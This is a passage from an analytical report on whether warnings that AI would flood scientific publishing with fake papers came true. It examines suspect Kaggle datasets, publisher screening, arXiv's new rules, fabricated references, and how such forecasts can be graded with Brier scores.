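Invented tables of numbers are even harder to recognise. The largest group of suspicious papers of this kind involves Kaggle, a website where people share datasets and practise machine learning. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues examined two popular Kaggle datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, that researchers had used to build models predicting a patient's risk. According to QUT (2026), the lead author's university, 125 peer-reviewed studies used the two datasets, although there was almost no information on who had collected the data or whether the patients were real. Barnett, who also worked on the study, told Kovac that the total was 135 papers for three datasets.

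Authors who named a source for the stroke data contradicted one another. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026) reports that two papers mentioned clinics in Bangladesh, while others credited clinical volunteers or electronic health records from the consulting firm McKinsey. Barnett said most of these authors were "clearly lying", since one dataset can't have come from all those places. An author who knowingly makes up a source has committed fraud, but some may have repeated a guess they read elsewhere. One paper stated that the origin was unknown but recommended clinical uses anyway.

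Publicity has had only a limited effect. By July 2026 journals had retracted several of the papers, including one in *Scientific Reports* that used a set of stroke images from Kaggle (Retraction Watch, *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*). Kaggle removed those images because a Canadian dental journal complained about copyright, not because the data were unreliable. More papers using the suspect datasets have appeared since.

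These are not confirmed cases of AI-invented data. Gibson and colleagues showed that the data have no known origin, but somebody could have made them up with a few lines of ordinary code or altered real records. The researchers who published the 125 studies may not have invented anything, since they could download the data in a minute. Barnett told Kovac that many researchers who want a dataset for a paper "don't ask questions", and that many journals don't either.

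Other evidence shows only that such fraud is possible. In 2023, researchers used GPT-4 to invent data for a set of cornea patients, and Taloni and colleagues later produced fake datasets that passed forensic checks. Both were demonstrations, and the researchers disclosed that the data were fabricated.

### Why a count of confirmed cases would mislead

To confirm that AI invented a paper's data, someone has to examine the data, establish that they are false, and show that AI rather than a person made them up. The last step usually requires a confession or a record of the chatbot session. Suppose that investigators examine the data behind 5% of papers with AI-invented data, prove the data false in 30% of those, and trace them to AI in 10% of the proven cases. Then 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.15% of the papers would become confirmed cases, or one or two in every thousand.

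A low count could therefore mean that AI-invented data is rare, or that it is common but seldom confirmed. Investigators would report one case a year if ten papers contained invented data and they confirmed one in ten, or if 10,000 papers did and they confirmed one in 10,000. Believers in the continuity view and in the data claim could both cite that case as support, and neither would have a reason to change their minds.

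The chance that the usual checks will catch an invented dataset is unknown. Researchers can measure it with a seeded test, in which they mix datasets they know to be invented with genuine ones, with a publisher's agreement, and count how many of the invented ones the checks catch. Using both AI-made and hand-made fakes would also show whether the AI-made ones are harder to detect.

The other requirement is an audit of raw data from randomly chosen papers, not only suspicious ones. Auditors would flag some genuine datasets and miss some invented ones, but a seeded test lets them correct for both errors. The estimated share of fakes is (q − f) / (s − f), where s is the share of fakes the checks catch, f is the share of genuine datasets they wrongly flag, and q is the share of audited papers they flag. For example, if the checks catch 40% of fakes, wrongly flag 1% of genuine datasets, and flag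 3% of audited papers, then about 5% of the papers contain invented data (0.02 / 0.39).

That figure would include data invented by hand. To estimate AI's contribution, auditors would have to apply the same checks to papers from 2025 and papers from before ChatGPT, for example from 2021, and compare the results. Even with perfect checks, auditors would need about 1,100 papers from each year to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%. Some authors would refuse to share their data, and those with invented data have the most reason to refuse. Auditors would have to report refusals separately for each year, because a rise in refusals could hide a rise in fraud.

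## Checking what publishers and preprint servers caught

Almost all the evidence so far comes from papers that reached print or a preprint server. Judging the defence claim, that fake papers would overwhelm peer review and publishers' screening, also requires evidence about papers that were kept out. Publishers and preprint servers have reported sharp rises in submissions and rejections since ChatGPT's release, but a rise in rejections doesn't necessarily mean that they stopped more fakes.

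### What screening looks for

Publishers used to rely mostly on trust, and looked into a paper when somebody complained. Many now check manuscripts at several points, according to *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), a report based on interviews with 18 specialists and commissioned by the International Association of Scientific, Technical and Medical Publishers (STM). Software examines a manuscript when it arrives. Staff watch for rigged reviews during peer review, and before acceptance they check whether the reviews had substance and what the authors changed in revision. Such checks might have stopped many of the Hindawi papers, since the first evidence against those came from the reviews.

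Notman, in a feature for Chemistry World, describes the signals that the software uses:

- Duplicate submissions: mills often send one manuscript to several journals at once, which an editor at one publisher can't normally see.
- Author networks: the software checks authors' earlier papers and retractions, and whether their institutions and email domains are real. Some programs also look for links between suspicious results, a method borrowed from bank fraud detection.
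- References: the cited works should exist, suit the topic and not come overwhelmingly from one group.
- Images: the software looks for signs of manipulation or AI generation.
- AI text: this is the weakest signal. Marie Soulière of the publisher Frontiers told Notman that adding a few typos is enough to fool a detector.

Most of these checks don't depend on how well a paper is written, so switching to an LLM does little to help a paper mill pass them. The check for duplicates may be an exception, because an LLM can reword each copy before the mill submits it.

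### The STM Integrity Hub

No single publisher sees all the journals a paper mill approaches, so STM runs the Integrity Hub, which screens manuscripts for many publishers. Work on it started before ChatGPT's release. ISSN's *Paper-mill detector put to the test* (2023) reports that 24 publishers and analytics firms had been collaborating for a year by January 2023 and were testing prototype detectors.

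A publisher's submission system passes a manuscript to the Hub, which checks it with tools from companies such as Clear Skies and tools that Elsevier and Springer Nature donated. The Hub sends any warning signs to the publisher, which decides whether to reject the manuscript, investigate it or send it to reviewers.

| | Manuscripts screened per month | Publishers | Tools | Stopped per month as suspected mill papers |
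|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 125,000 | over 35 | 15 | about 1,000 (0.8%) |
| June 2026 | 200,000 | over 50 | 20 | about 1,000 (0.5%) |

The figures come from two versions of the same fact sheet, STM (2025) and STM (2026). Screening grew by 60%, but the number of manuscripts stopped did not change. The publishers that joined later may receive fewer papers from paper mills, or mills may have learned to avoid the checks. Or perhaps STM didn't update the number of manuscripts stopped, since the June version still gives September 2025 as the date of its data.

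Whether 1,000 a month is a lot depends on how many mill papers publishers receive. Adam Day estimated that 2% of published papers came from mills. If the same share of the 125,000 manuscripts did, publishers were stopping at most 1,000 of 2,500, or 40%. If the share was 10%, as Scancar and colleagues assumed for cancer research, publishers were stopping at most 8%.

Many of the papers the Hub catches may be duplicates. In 2024 the Hub's check found that about 1% of manuscripts were duplicates, according to *A community-driven boost for research integrity*, an article on Elsevier's website. Publishers later estimated that about half of all duplicates came from mills. At 125,000 manuscripts a month, that would be about 625 mill papers, over half of the 1,000. Mills could therefore weaken one of the Hub's most productive checks by using an LLM to reword each copy.

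### More submissions and more rejections

According to its *Research Integrity* page, Springer Nature received over 2.3 million submissions in 2024 and over 3.1 million in 2025, an increase of about 35%. The number of articles it published rose by only 12%, so the ratio of published articles to submissions fell from 21% to 17%. These totals don't separate rejections for suspected fraud from the far more common rejections for weak or unsuitable work.

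ScholarOne is software that journals from many publishers use to receive and manage manuscripts. *The Pressure Point* (Hansen, 2026) reports that ScholarOne handled 3.86 million submissions in 2025, 7% more than in 2024. In the first quarter of 2026, submissions were 33% higher than a year earlier.

Josh Dahl, who runs ScholarOne, reports in *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026) that desk rejections, in which an editor turns down a manuscript without sending it to reviewers, grew by 72% from 2022 to 2025, while all decisions grew by 43%. Editors issued 1.69 desk rejections for every acceptance in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025. These figures imply that acceptances grew by about 17% (1.72 × 1.69 / 2.49 ≈ 1.17). Journals were accepting a smaller share of what they received, which one would not expect if they had stopped filtering. But a desk rejection doesn't show that a paper was fraudulent, and an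 editor who can't find reviewers may reject papers that would have gone out for review in 2022.

Dahl also found the fastest growth at the smallest journals. Those with fewer than 15 submissions a quarter in 2025 received 81% more submissions in early 2026, compared with 20% more at journals with over 1,500. He suggests that people submitting low-effort AI papers may be targeting journals with little capacity to screen them, though he says he can't confirm this from the data. Part of the difference may be a statistical effect, because journals that were small in 2025 include new ones and some that had an unusually slow quarter, and both would tend to grow anyway.

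Reviewers are in shorter supply. NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026) summarises ScholarOne data from 2018 onwards. The pool of reviewers grew by 54% and invitations more than doubled, but the share of invitations that reviewers accepted fell from 43% to 22%. If invitations had exactly doubled, reviewers would have agreed to only about 2% more reviews than in 2018 (2 × 22/43 ≈ 1.02), or about a third fewer per reviewer.

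The strain is real, and it supports the workload part of the defence claim. AI isn't the only cause, since Dahl notes that reviewer fatigue began before the recent surge. Silverchair, which owns ScholarOne, itself warns that talk of a crisis in peer review benefits publishers, vendors and funders.

Submissions to *Organization Science*, a management journal, rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release. Its editors studied 6,957 submissions from January 2021 to February 2026 and found that heavier AI use went with weaker prose and higher rejection rates, according to The Brighter Side of News' *AI is flooding peer review*. Submissions have not surged in every field. In *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, the economist Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) estimates that 25–50% of economics working papers contained AI writing by summer 2026, but he found less dramatic growth in submissions to the conferences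 and journals that gave him data.

### Manuscripts with suspicious references

Fabricated references give screeners something definite to count. Naddaf and Quill collected three figures for submissions, which measure different things.

| | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frontiers | Manuscripts flagged for possible problems with references | About 5% of manuscripts |
| *Review of International Political Economy* | Manuscripts rejected for fake references | 25% of some 100 in January 2026 |
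| ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference | Manuscripts with flagged citations | About 1,000 |

The Frontiers figure includes references to retracted or irrelevant works, and the publisher acknowledges that some flags are wrong. The 25% is more reliable, because Alison Johnston, the journal's co-lead editor, checks suspicious references by hand. But it covers only one journal for one month. Even if January was typical, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 18% to 34%. Johnston began these checks only in 2025, so there is no earlier rate for comparison.

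For ICLR, the detection company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations and picked out 9,000 to check by hand. If an average manuscript cites 40 works, the 700,000 citations came from about 17,500 manuscripts, and the 1,000 manuscripts with flagged citations were nearly 6% of the total. The organisers rejected every paper in which they confirmed a hallucinated reference, but declined to say how many they rejected.

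The ICLR figures also suggest about nine flagged citations per affected manuscript, whereas most affected papers in the Lancet audit had one or two fabricated references. The difference may arise because screening removes the worst cases and leaves the mild ones, but the fields also differ, and many of the 9,000 ICLR flags were for lesser faults such as broken DOIs.

Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws submissions with hallucinated references. Sage and Taylor & Francis may instead ask for a revision if the errors don't affect the conclusions or suggest wider misconduct. Allowing a revision is fair to a careless author, but it also lets a paper mill replace the fake references and publish the paper without that sign of fraud.

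### A tenfold gap and an 85% pass-through

Grounded AI found that fake references were ten times as common in submissions as in published papers, which suggests that journals keep many of them out. But Zhao and colleagues found that about 85% of the fake references in the bioRxiv preprints they studied remained in the journal versions.

Both can be right, since the 85% leaves out rejected papers. Suppose that journals receive 10,000 manuscripts and accept 2,000:

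| | Manuscripts | Fake references when submitted | Fake references in print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 2,000 | 47 | 40 |
| Rejected | 8,000 | 1,953 | – |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,000 | 40 |

In this example, the submissions contain one fake reference for every five manuscripts, and the published papers contain one for every 50. But 40 of the 47 fakes in the accepted manuscripts (85%) are still there in print. The journals keep out nearly 98% of the fake references without anyone needing to check a reference list, because the manuscripts with the most fakes are also weak in other ways. The tenfold gap is therefore good evidence that journals reject bad papers, but not that they recognise fake references.

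arXiv let through 78.8% of hallucinated references. The rate of hallucinated references was 4.5 times as high in rejected submissions as in accepted ones. If both groups had reference lists of similar length, arXiv rejected only about 6% of submissions, which is too few to remove most of the hallucinated references even if it chose fairly well.

### New rules at arXiv

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016. Its announcement of a new limit, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), gives 20,569 for September 2024 and 40,363 for September 2026. Monthly submissions roughly doubled over the first eight years and again over the next two. Staff and volunteer moderators also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026.

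arXiv changed its rules four times in a year:

- October 2025: authors of review articles and position papers in computer science must show that the work has passed peer review elsewhere, as *Attention Authors* (2025) announced. arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and presented this as enforcing an old rule, according to 404 Media.
- January 2026: new authors need an endorsement from an established one. An academic email address had previously been enough.
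- May 2026: authors who submit unchecked AI output risk a one-year ban.
- October 2026: each author may submit two papers a month and have three under consideration at a time.

The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors didn't check what an LLM wrote. Tay lists arXiv's examples: hallucinated references, a chatbot's comments left in the text, and placeholder data left in place of real results. After the year-long ban, authors must get each paper accepted at a peer-reviewed venue before arXiv will take it.

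Integrity researchers welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Zhao and colleagues estimated 3,353 hallucinated references for August 2025. If each affected paper contained two, moderators would have had nearly 1,700 cases to find and prove from that month alone. The rule also depends on authors leaving traces, so a dishonest author can avoid punishment by proofreading.

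The October limit caps each author's submissions, so it doesn't depend on recognising AI text. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that "a relatively small proportion of authors" were submitting large numbers of poor papers and taking up moderators' time, Gault (2026) reports. The cap directly restricts those authors, but it would do less against a paper mill, which can sell every paper to different customers. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap and accepts that AI also helps honest researchers work faster, so junk can't account for the whole doubling of submissions.

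Other evidence does suggest that quality has fallen. arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, found a spike in its rejection rate since 2023, according to Data & Society. Moderators at engrXiv, a smaller server for engineering, declined roughly half of all submissions in 2025 after an influx of plausible but empty AI-written papers (*Wrap of 2025*, 2025). They also say they became stricter, so the figure partly reflects a change in standards.

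### New rules at journals

Some journals have turned against formulaic papers based on public datasets, such as the NHANES papers. The STM report describes an unnamed publisher that saw a surge in what it called "fast-turn science". Its staff wrote rules on how authors must validate such results, and began rejecting manuscripts that didn't meet the rules without sending them to reviewers. They also tracked whether the number and quality of submissions changed.

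This kind of rule rejects worthless analyses no matter who wrote them, so nobody has to prove fraud or AI use. But it will make later counts harder to interpret, because a drop in published formulaic papers in 2027 could mean either that people stopped writing them or that journals stopped accepting them.

Rules on disclosing AI use seem to have less effect. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, the political scientist Munger (2026) reports receiving three manuscripts to review within two months that he judged to be largely or substantially AI-generated. All three journals required authors to disclose AI use, but each disclosure was missing or incomplete. He told the editors, who said they would not act on it. Three cases that one reviewer recognised by their style are weak evidence, but authors have little reason to follow a disclosure rule that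 editors don't enforce.

### Who reports the figures

The organisations behind most of these numbers have a financial interest in them. Grounded AI and GPTZero sell detection tools, and STM charges publishers to use the Hub, so high counts help them show that their tools are needed.

Publishers want to appear vigilant, but many also earn a fee for each paper they accept. For Better Science (2026), a blog often critical of publishers, makes this argument about Springer Nature's *Scientific Reports*. The publisher said it had added almost 200 staff for initial checks and research integrity. The following year, the journal's output rose 47%, from 32,181 papers to 47,363. The blog doubts that staff could have checked so many papers properly. Fast growth doesn't prove that the checks were inadequate, but the 15,000 extra papers equal more than a quarter of the rise in Springer Nature's total output.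 That is a reason not to treat the company's falling acceptance rate as proof of stricter standards everywhere.

### Where rejected manuscripts go

A rising share of suspicious manuscripts can result from better screening, because a rejected fake usually goes to another journal and each new attempt counts as a submission. Suppose that 5% of new papers are fake, and that authors send a fake to three journals on average and an honest paper to two. Fakes then make up 7% of submissions. If better screening raises the average for fakes to six journals, their share rises to 14% (0.05 × 6 / (0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 2)), even though the number of fake papers hasn't changed.

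Resubmission also weakens the defence. If every journal independently rejects 80% of the fakes it receives, a mill that tries up to six journals has a 74% chance of publishing each fake (1 − 0.8⁶). At a 95% rejection rate, the chance is 26%. A mill needs only one acceptance, so the least careful journals matter most, and many of those journals don't use the Hub.

To measure the share of fakes that reach print, publishers would have to track how many manuscripts they rejected for suspected fraud later appeared elsewhere. The Hub's duplicate check compares manuscripts under consideration at different publishers, so it would also need to keep a record of rejected ones. Comparing manuscripts rejected in 2023 with those rejected in 2026, over the same length of follow-up, would show whether the journals' combined defences had weakened.

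## Grading the forecasts

The early warnings about AI and fake papers did not include probabilities, but a grader can still check whether each forecast was right about the direction, size, timing and mechanism (how AI would cause the change). The last column of the table gives a judgement of how well each grade would hold up against new evidence.

| Forecast | Direction | Size | Timing | Mechanism | Main measure | Firmness |
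|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume claim | Right for formulaic papers, unproven for fraud | About twice the forecast in nine health datasets; no excess in retractions | Growth mostly from 2023 to 2025 | Partly right: public data and templates mattered too | Papers per dataset against the earlier trend | Moderate for formulaic papers, low for fraud |
| Detection claim | Probably right | Unknown | Premature in 2023, more plausible in 2026 | Partly wrong: honest authors' use of AI hides the fakes | Detector tests and editors' experience | Low |
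| Data claim | Unproven | Unknown | Unknown | Overlooked the appeal of real public data | Demonstrations | Very low |
| Defence claim | Right about workload | Strained, but still filtering | Sharpest in 2025 and 2026 | Partly right: honest authors also submit more | Submissions and rejections | High for workload, low for fakes that got through |
| Continuity view | Right about incentives | Right for retractions, too low for formulaic papers | Right that the growth began before ChatGPT | Mostly right | The no-AI trend | Moderate |

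### The volume claim

Two measures rose clearly faster than their earlier trends. References to works that don't exist became more than ten times as common in about three years. The number of papers using nine public health datasets reached 23,005 in 2025, about twice the 11,428 that Spick and colleagues had forecast from earlier years. But retractions in 2025 were below the trend expected without AI, and the number of cancer papers that Scancar and colleagues flagged as resembling mill products fell slightly after 2022.

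The invented references look more like carelessness than fraud. Most affected papers contain only one or two, and Zhao and colleagues found that their rate fell sharply as the number of authors grew. Paper mills sell places on the author list, so they earn more from papers with several authors. If mills had produced most of the invented references, the rate should have risen with the number of authors. This doesn't rule out fraud by people working alone, such as the ambitious authors whom Kendall and Teixeira da Silva expected to turn out AI-written papers.

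The health papers are harder to judge. Spick and colleagues say the nine datasets show the hallmarks of exploitation by paper mills. China's share of these papers rose from 27% in 2022 to 45% in 2025, which suggests that templates or organised production spread faster there than elsewhere. Neither templates nor organised production would prove that anyone invented data or sold authorships.

The forecast may also be too low. The team used a standard method called ARIMA, which works from the change in the count from one year to the next. It tends to miss growth when the yearly increases keep getting larger, as they do when a count keeps doubling. If formulaic papers were already doubling regularly before ChatGPT, some of the 11,577 papers above the forecast would have appeared anyway. Even so, reaching 23,005 papers took growth of 44% a year, while the scientific literature as a whole grows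 by about 5%.

The number of formulaic papers probably rose beyond the trend, but most of them have not been shown to be fraudulent. The claim that AI caused this rise is an inference from the timing, the similar titles and AI's ability to do this work.

### The detection claim

Two experts disagree about whether people can still recognise a fake. Elisabeth Bik said in September 2026 that it is no longer possible to tell real from fake, according to Sun Media's *AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊* (2026), which summarises a MedPage Today report. Invented references used to reveal AI papers, but newer models can produce papers with no visible mistakes. Mohammad Hosseini, who helped evaluate about 500 submissions in 2025 as an editor of the journal *Accountability in Research*, is more confident. He says in Undark's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?* (2026) that editors have "a good nose" for AI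 papers because they can be very incoherent.

Hosseini and Bik may be talking about different papers. Suppose AI wrote 100 of the 500 submissions and 30 of those were incoherent. An editor could catch all 30, feel confident, and never learn about the other 70. Hosseini's experience therefore shows that incoherent AI papers still arrive, but not how many coherent ones he missed. Bik's claim is just as hard to check, because nobody can count undetected fakes.

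AI detectors can't distinguish a paper that an LLM wrote from one in which it only corrected the grammar, as Gray explains in an article by 王 (2026), *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*. Most biomedical papers from late 2025 show signs of LLM help, so even a perfect detector of AI text would mostly flag honest authors. Many early warnings assumed that AI text would become impossible to recognise. It is fairly easy to recognise in large collections of papers, but this no longer helps much in finding fraud.

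Some checks look for paper-mill templates instead of AI text. Three journals from one large publisher now run the model built by Scancar and colleagues on cancer manuscripts. The journals don't tell authors when the model flags a manuscript, so that mills can't learn to avoid it. Staff make the final decision. The team collected no data during this trial, so the trial can't show whether the model still works on new fakes.

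The claim that fakes are getting harder to detect is probably right, since fakers can now avoid garbled synonyms and invented references. But nobody has compared how well reviewers detect AI-made fakes and handmade ones, which would settle the question. Reviewers were already missing fakes that an attentive reader would have caught, so AI can't explain all the failures since 2022.

### The data claim

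Taloni's team showed that AI can invent data that pass forensic checks, but nobody has a good estimate of how often such data are published. This claim can't be graded on size or timing until someone audits the raw data behind a random sample of papers.

A drop in reported image reuse might be an early sign that paper mills were switching to AI-generated images. Richardson and colleagues examined 2,213 papers that PubPeer users had reported for having images in common. About 41% dated from 2019 or 2020, and fewer than 9% from 2021 or later. But the team collected the reports in early 2024, and people can take years to notice a duplicate. The drop also began in 2021, before the popular image generators came out, so delayed discovery is the more likely explanation.

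The study also found traces of LLM use in 58% of results sections in biomedical papers in December 2025, compared with 78% of discussion sections. 王 reports that Dmitry Kobak, who worked on the study, is concerned about the figure for results sections because LLMs tend to make up data. An LLM asked only to describe a table might insert a wrong number that the author doesn't notice. That would harm the literature, but it would be carelessness rather than fraud.

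The clearest surge so far was in papers based on real health data, which a forecast limited to invented data would have missed.

### The defence claim

Peer review is clearly under more strain, although AI isn't the only cause. This conclusion is based on large counts of submissions and review invitations and is unlikely to change.

Fakes may not have overwhelmed the defences, because publishers can adapt, at least when the worthless papers share an obvious feature. According to Sun Media's summary, Elena Vicario, head of research integrity at Frontiers, said the publisher rejected more than 12,000 manuscripts in one year for being simple queries of public data, over 3,000 of them based on NHANES. Such papers must now include new experiments or further data from the authors' own institution. Meeting this rule honestly would be expensive for a paper mill.

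Ivan Oransky is less optimistic. "We need to be more honest about how strained the system is," he says in Genetic Literacy Project's *Is AI the solution to combating soaring cases of scientific publishing fraud?* (2025), which also reports that some experts compare using screening software to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. The distribution of invented references across journals gives this view some support. Zhao and colleagues found the highest rates in the least influential tenth of biomedical journals and the lowest in the top tenth, but no consistent pattern in between, so weak checking is not limited to the worst journals.

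Some journals were in serious trouble regardless of how much AI contributed. Scancar and colleagues cite estimates that between 2% and 46% of submissions come from paper mills, depending on the journal. A journal at 46% is overwhelmed by almost any standard, while one at 2% may be barely affected, so a single verdict can't describe all of publishing. Nobody knows whether the share of fakes that reach print has risen since 2022.

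### The continuity view

People who held the continuity view predicted that fraud would roughly follow its earlier trend. Retractions and flagged cancer papers did not rise above that trend, though both measures can miss recent AI fakes. The nine health datasets are the main evidence against the view.

But their growth was very uneven. Across all 36 datasets that Spick and colleagues examined, the median increase in papers from 2022 to 2025 was only 20%. The number of papers using The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of tumour data, fell by a fifth. As with genomics papers, access to an LLM was not enough to cause a surge, which fits the continuity view's emphasis on career incentives.

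But the pressure to publish was already strong in 2021, so it can't by itself explain the sudden change. Something else must have allowed people to respond to that pressure faster. LLMs are one candidate, and the free software that loads survey data into analysis programs is another. The strict continuity view, that AI changes only the tools, is therefore doubtful.

Narayanan was right about incentives but almost certainly wrong in his related prediction that serious scientists were unlikely to use ChatGPT to generate abstracts. By September 2023, surveys cited by Gray suggested that perhaps 25–30% of researchers had used LLM tools to help write manuscripts. Many of them may only have corrected their English, but later estimates point to much heavier use.

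### The strongest case that the warnings came true

One piece of evidence for the warnings is the paper that Barnett and a colleague produced in half an hour, which matches Kendall and Teixeira da Silva's prediction that weeks of work would shrink to hours or minutes. Barnett and Spick (2026) write in *Research integrity is locked into an arms race with agentic AI slop* that AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, can now do such work without a person checking each stage.

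Published papers show only part of the effect, because people evidently wrote far more formulaic papers than journals published. Papers using the nine datasets exceeded their forecast by 11,577, and Frontiers alone rejected more simple public-data manuscripts than that in a year. The two figures may partly overlap, since other journals may have published some of the rejected manuscripts.

A defender can also argue that retractions haven't risen because journals take a year or more to retract a paper and AI fakes contain fewer obvious mistakes. Sun Media says that authors accused of fraud can use AI to write long rebuttals, which an editor then has to read. If accusations take more work to resolve, retractions could fall while fraud increases. Ioannidis told IAI TV that the share of entirely fake biomedical papers is increasing.

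Few retractions and few proven fakes are also what we would expect to see if AI fraud were rare, which weakens this case. There is good evidence that worthless papers have increased, but the argument that fraud has increased depends largely on reasons why it would go undetected.

### The strongest case that they mistook an old industry for an AI effect

A sceptic can point out that fraud was already growing very fast before ChatGPT. The threefold rise over three years in the nine datasets means doubling about every 1.9 years, which is close to the slower estimate for suspected mill papers before ChatGPT. Some of the surge may also come from mills that switched from laboratory studies to public data.

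Barnett and Spick write that scientific fakery was always a problem but that "cases of fraud have been isolated". However, Richardson and colleagues found that the broker ARDA had advertised 188 journals since 2018, and that about ten times as many journals published suspected mill papers as the main indexes removed each year. Anyone who believes that fraud was isolated until recently will tend to see organised fraud as new, and may then blame AI for an industry that existed before it.

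Once ordinary research is excluded, the number of formulaic papers in these datasets probably grew faster than even the 18-month doubling, which weakens the sceptic's case. Also, no one has shown that mills moved to these datasets from elsewhere.

On present evidence, the sceptic has the better case about fraud, and the defender has the better case about worthless papers. They could agree on every figure and still disagree about the verdict, because the early warnings often used "fake" for both fraudulent and worthless papers. Much of the evidence comes from overlapping groups of researchers. Jennifer Byrne co-wrote the three studies that matter most here, by Richardson and colleagues, Scancar and colleagues, and Spick and colleagues. The overlap doesn't make the studies wrong, but an independent team might have chosen different data or a different baseline.

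### Oransky, Byrne and Hanson

Oransky's description of AI as an accelerant falls between the volume claim and the continuity view. Bradford reports that Oransky compares the pressure to publish to kindling and paper mills to gasoline, and is unsure whether anyone can now put the fire out. In his account, incentives started the problem and AI makes it grow faster, so he wants universities to stop rewarding large numbers of papers.

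If AI accelerates fraud, fraud should rise above the trend expected without AI. Retractions haven't risen above that trend, but Oransky also thinks they mostly reflect how hard people look for fraud. If he's right, retractions can't confirm or refute his claim about AI. His judgement draws on long experience of individual cases and deserves some weight, but it isn't a measurement of AI's effect.

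Byrne welcomes retractions because they remove unreliable work, and thinks there should be more. Data from Richardson and colleagues support her. Journals had retracted only 28.7% of the 29,956 suspected mill papers the team could trace, and the team expects the final share to be around 25%. In her view, then, the fall in retractions since 2023 is not clearly good news, because journals may have published fewer fakes or may have stopped retracting old ones.

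She also worries that fake papers may lead other scientists to spend time and money trying to repeat experiments that never took place. Mark Hanson, an immunologist at the University of Exeter who also studies scientific publishing, is less worried. "I don't think retractions do all that much," he told Bradford. He said that researchers simply move on from bad studies, and that a warning note on a fraudulent paper would be enough.

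Hanson considers the number of papers a more pressing problem than whether they are fraudulent, because a pointless but honest paper takes up as much of a reviewer's time as a fake one. PubMed has added more than a million biomedical papers a year since 2011 and more than 1.5 million a year since 2020. One study that Bradford cites valued the time scientists spend on peer review at about a billion dollars a year. Hanson also argues that there are too many fakes, with new ones always appearing, to hunt them down one by one.

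He is probably right about the burden on reviewers, and LLMs add to it by helping honest researchers write more. But the growth he describes began long before ChatGPT, and he blames it on career incentives and on publishers that accept papers after minimal review. He may also be too relaxed about bad studies. Researchers cited the simple NHANES papers on vitamin D and depression far more often than the careful analysis that found no link between the two.

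### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster says they will. Of all the events to which someone gives a 70% chance, about 70% should occur. Checking this takes many forecasts, and a single prediction can't establish it. If a well-calibrated forecaster makes ten independent predictions at 70%, anywhere from five to nine of them will come true about 92% of the time.

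The Brier score measures the error of a single forecast. It is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. The average score over many forecasts is a measure of accuracy that depends partly on calibration.

Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening. Saying 80% gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Claiming certainty gives 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, which is worse. Exaggerating a warning to get attention therefore worsens the forecaster's score on average.

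The table shows how much the definition of "flood" matters when grading the prediction "AI will cause a flood of fake papers by the end of 2025". Each row uses a different test for "flood", with outcomes taken from measurements made since. The probabilities are invented, with an alarmed forecaster giving the prediction 80% and a sceptical one giving it 30%.

| Test for a "flood" | Happened? | Alarmed forecaster (80%) | Sceptical forecaster (30%) |
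|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1% of papers from 2025 cite a work that does not exist | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| NHANES papers in 2025 exceed the range forecast from earlier years | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Retractions in 2025 exceed the no-AI trend | No | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Flagged cancer papers more than double from 2022 to 2024 | No | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The alarmed forecaster does very well on the first two tests and badly on the others, and the sceptic does the reverse. Each forecaster's predictions are the same in every test, so a grader who picks the test after seeing the results can make either of them the winner.

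None of the four tests matches the forecast exactly. Most papers with an invented reference are not fake, and a flood of NHANES papers need not involve fraud. Retractions come too late, and a model trained on old templates may miss new fakes. A test can also be met even if AI had no effect. If "flood" meant that more than 5% of biomedical papers were entirely fake, the 5.8% estimate for 2023 that Ioannidis cites would meet that threshold, even though many of that year's papers were written too early for an LLM to have produced them.

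The actual warnings can't get a Brier score because "could" is not a probability. If the event happened, Grimaldi and Ehrler would score 0.81 if their "could" meant a 10% chance, but 0.16 if it meant 60%. Nobody can tell which they meant, so it would be wrong to call the early forecasters well or badly calibrated. The same is true of Narayanan and the others who expected less change.

The forecasts can be compared with what happened only on direction, size, timing and mechanism, and Gray's matches best. Gray predicted that LLM-assisted writing would keep rising, and Gray and other teams later found that it did, through 2024 and into 2025. The forecast was right about direction and timing, but it specified no size and was not about fraud.

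## How to write a forecast of AI misuse that can be graded

Gray's forecast was the easiest to grade because it specified what to count and over what period. Most of the other early warnings left out one or both, so anyone checking them has to choose what is missing after seeing the results. The next forecaster can avoid this by specifying in advance the act being predicted, how to measure it, the trend expected without AI, the delay before cases come to light, the probability, and who decides whether the forecast came true.

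### The act and the measure

Kendall and Teixeira da Silva expected databases to "become awash" with papers containing ChatGPT's text. Taken literally, that has more or less happened. Most biomedical papers from late 2025 show signs of LLM help. But many of those papers report honest research, so the forecast could have come true without any fraud.

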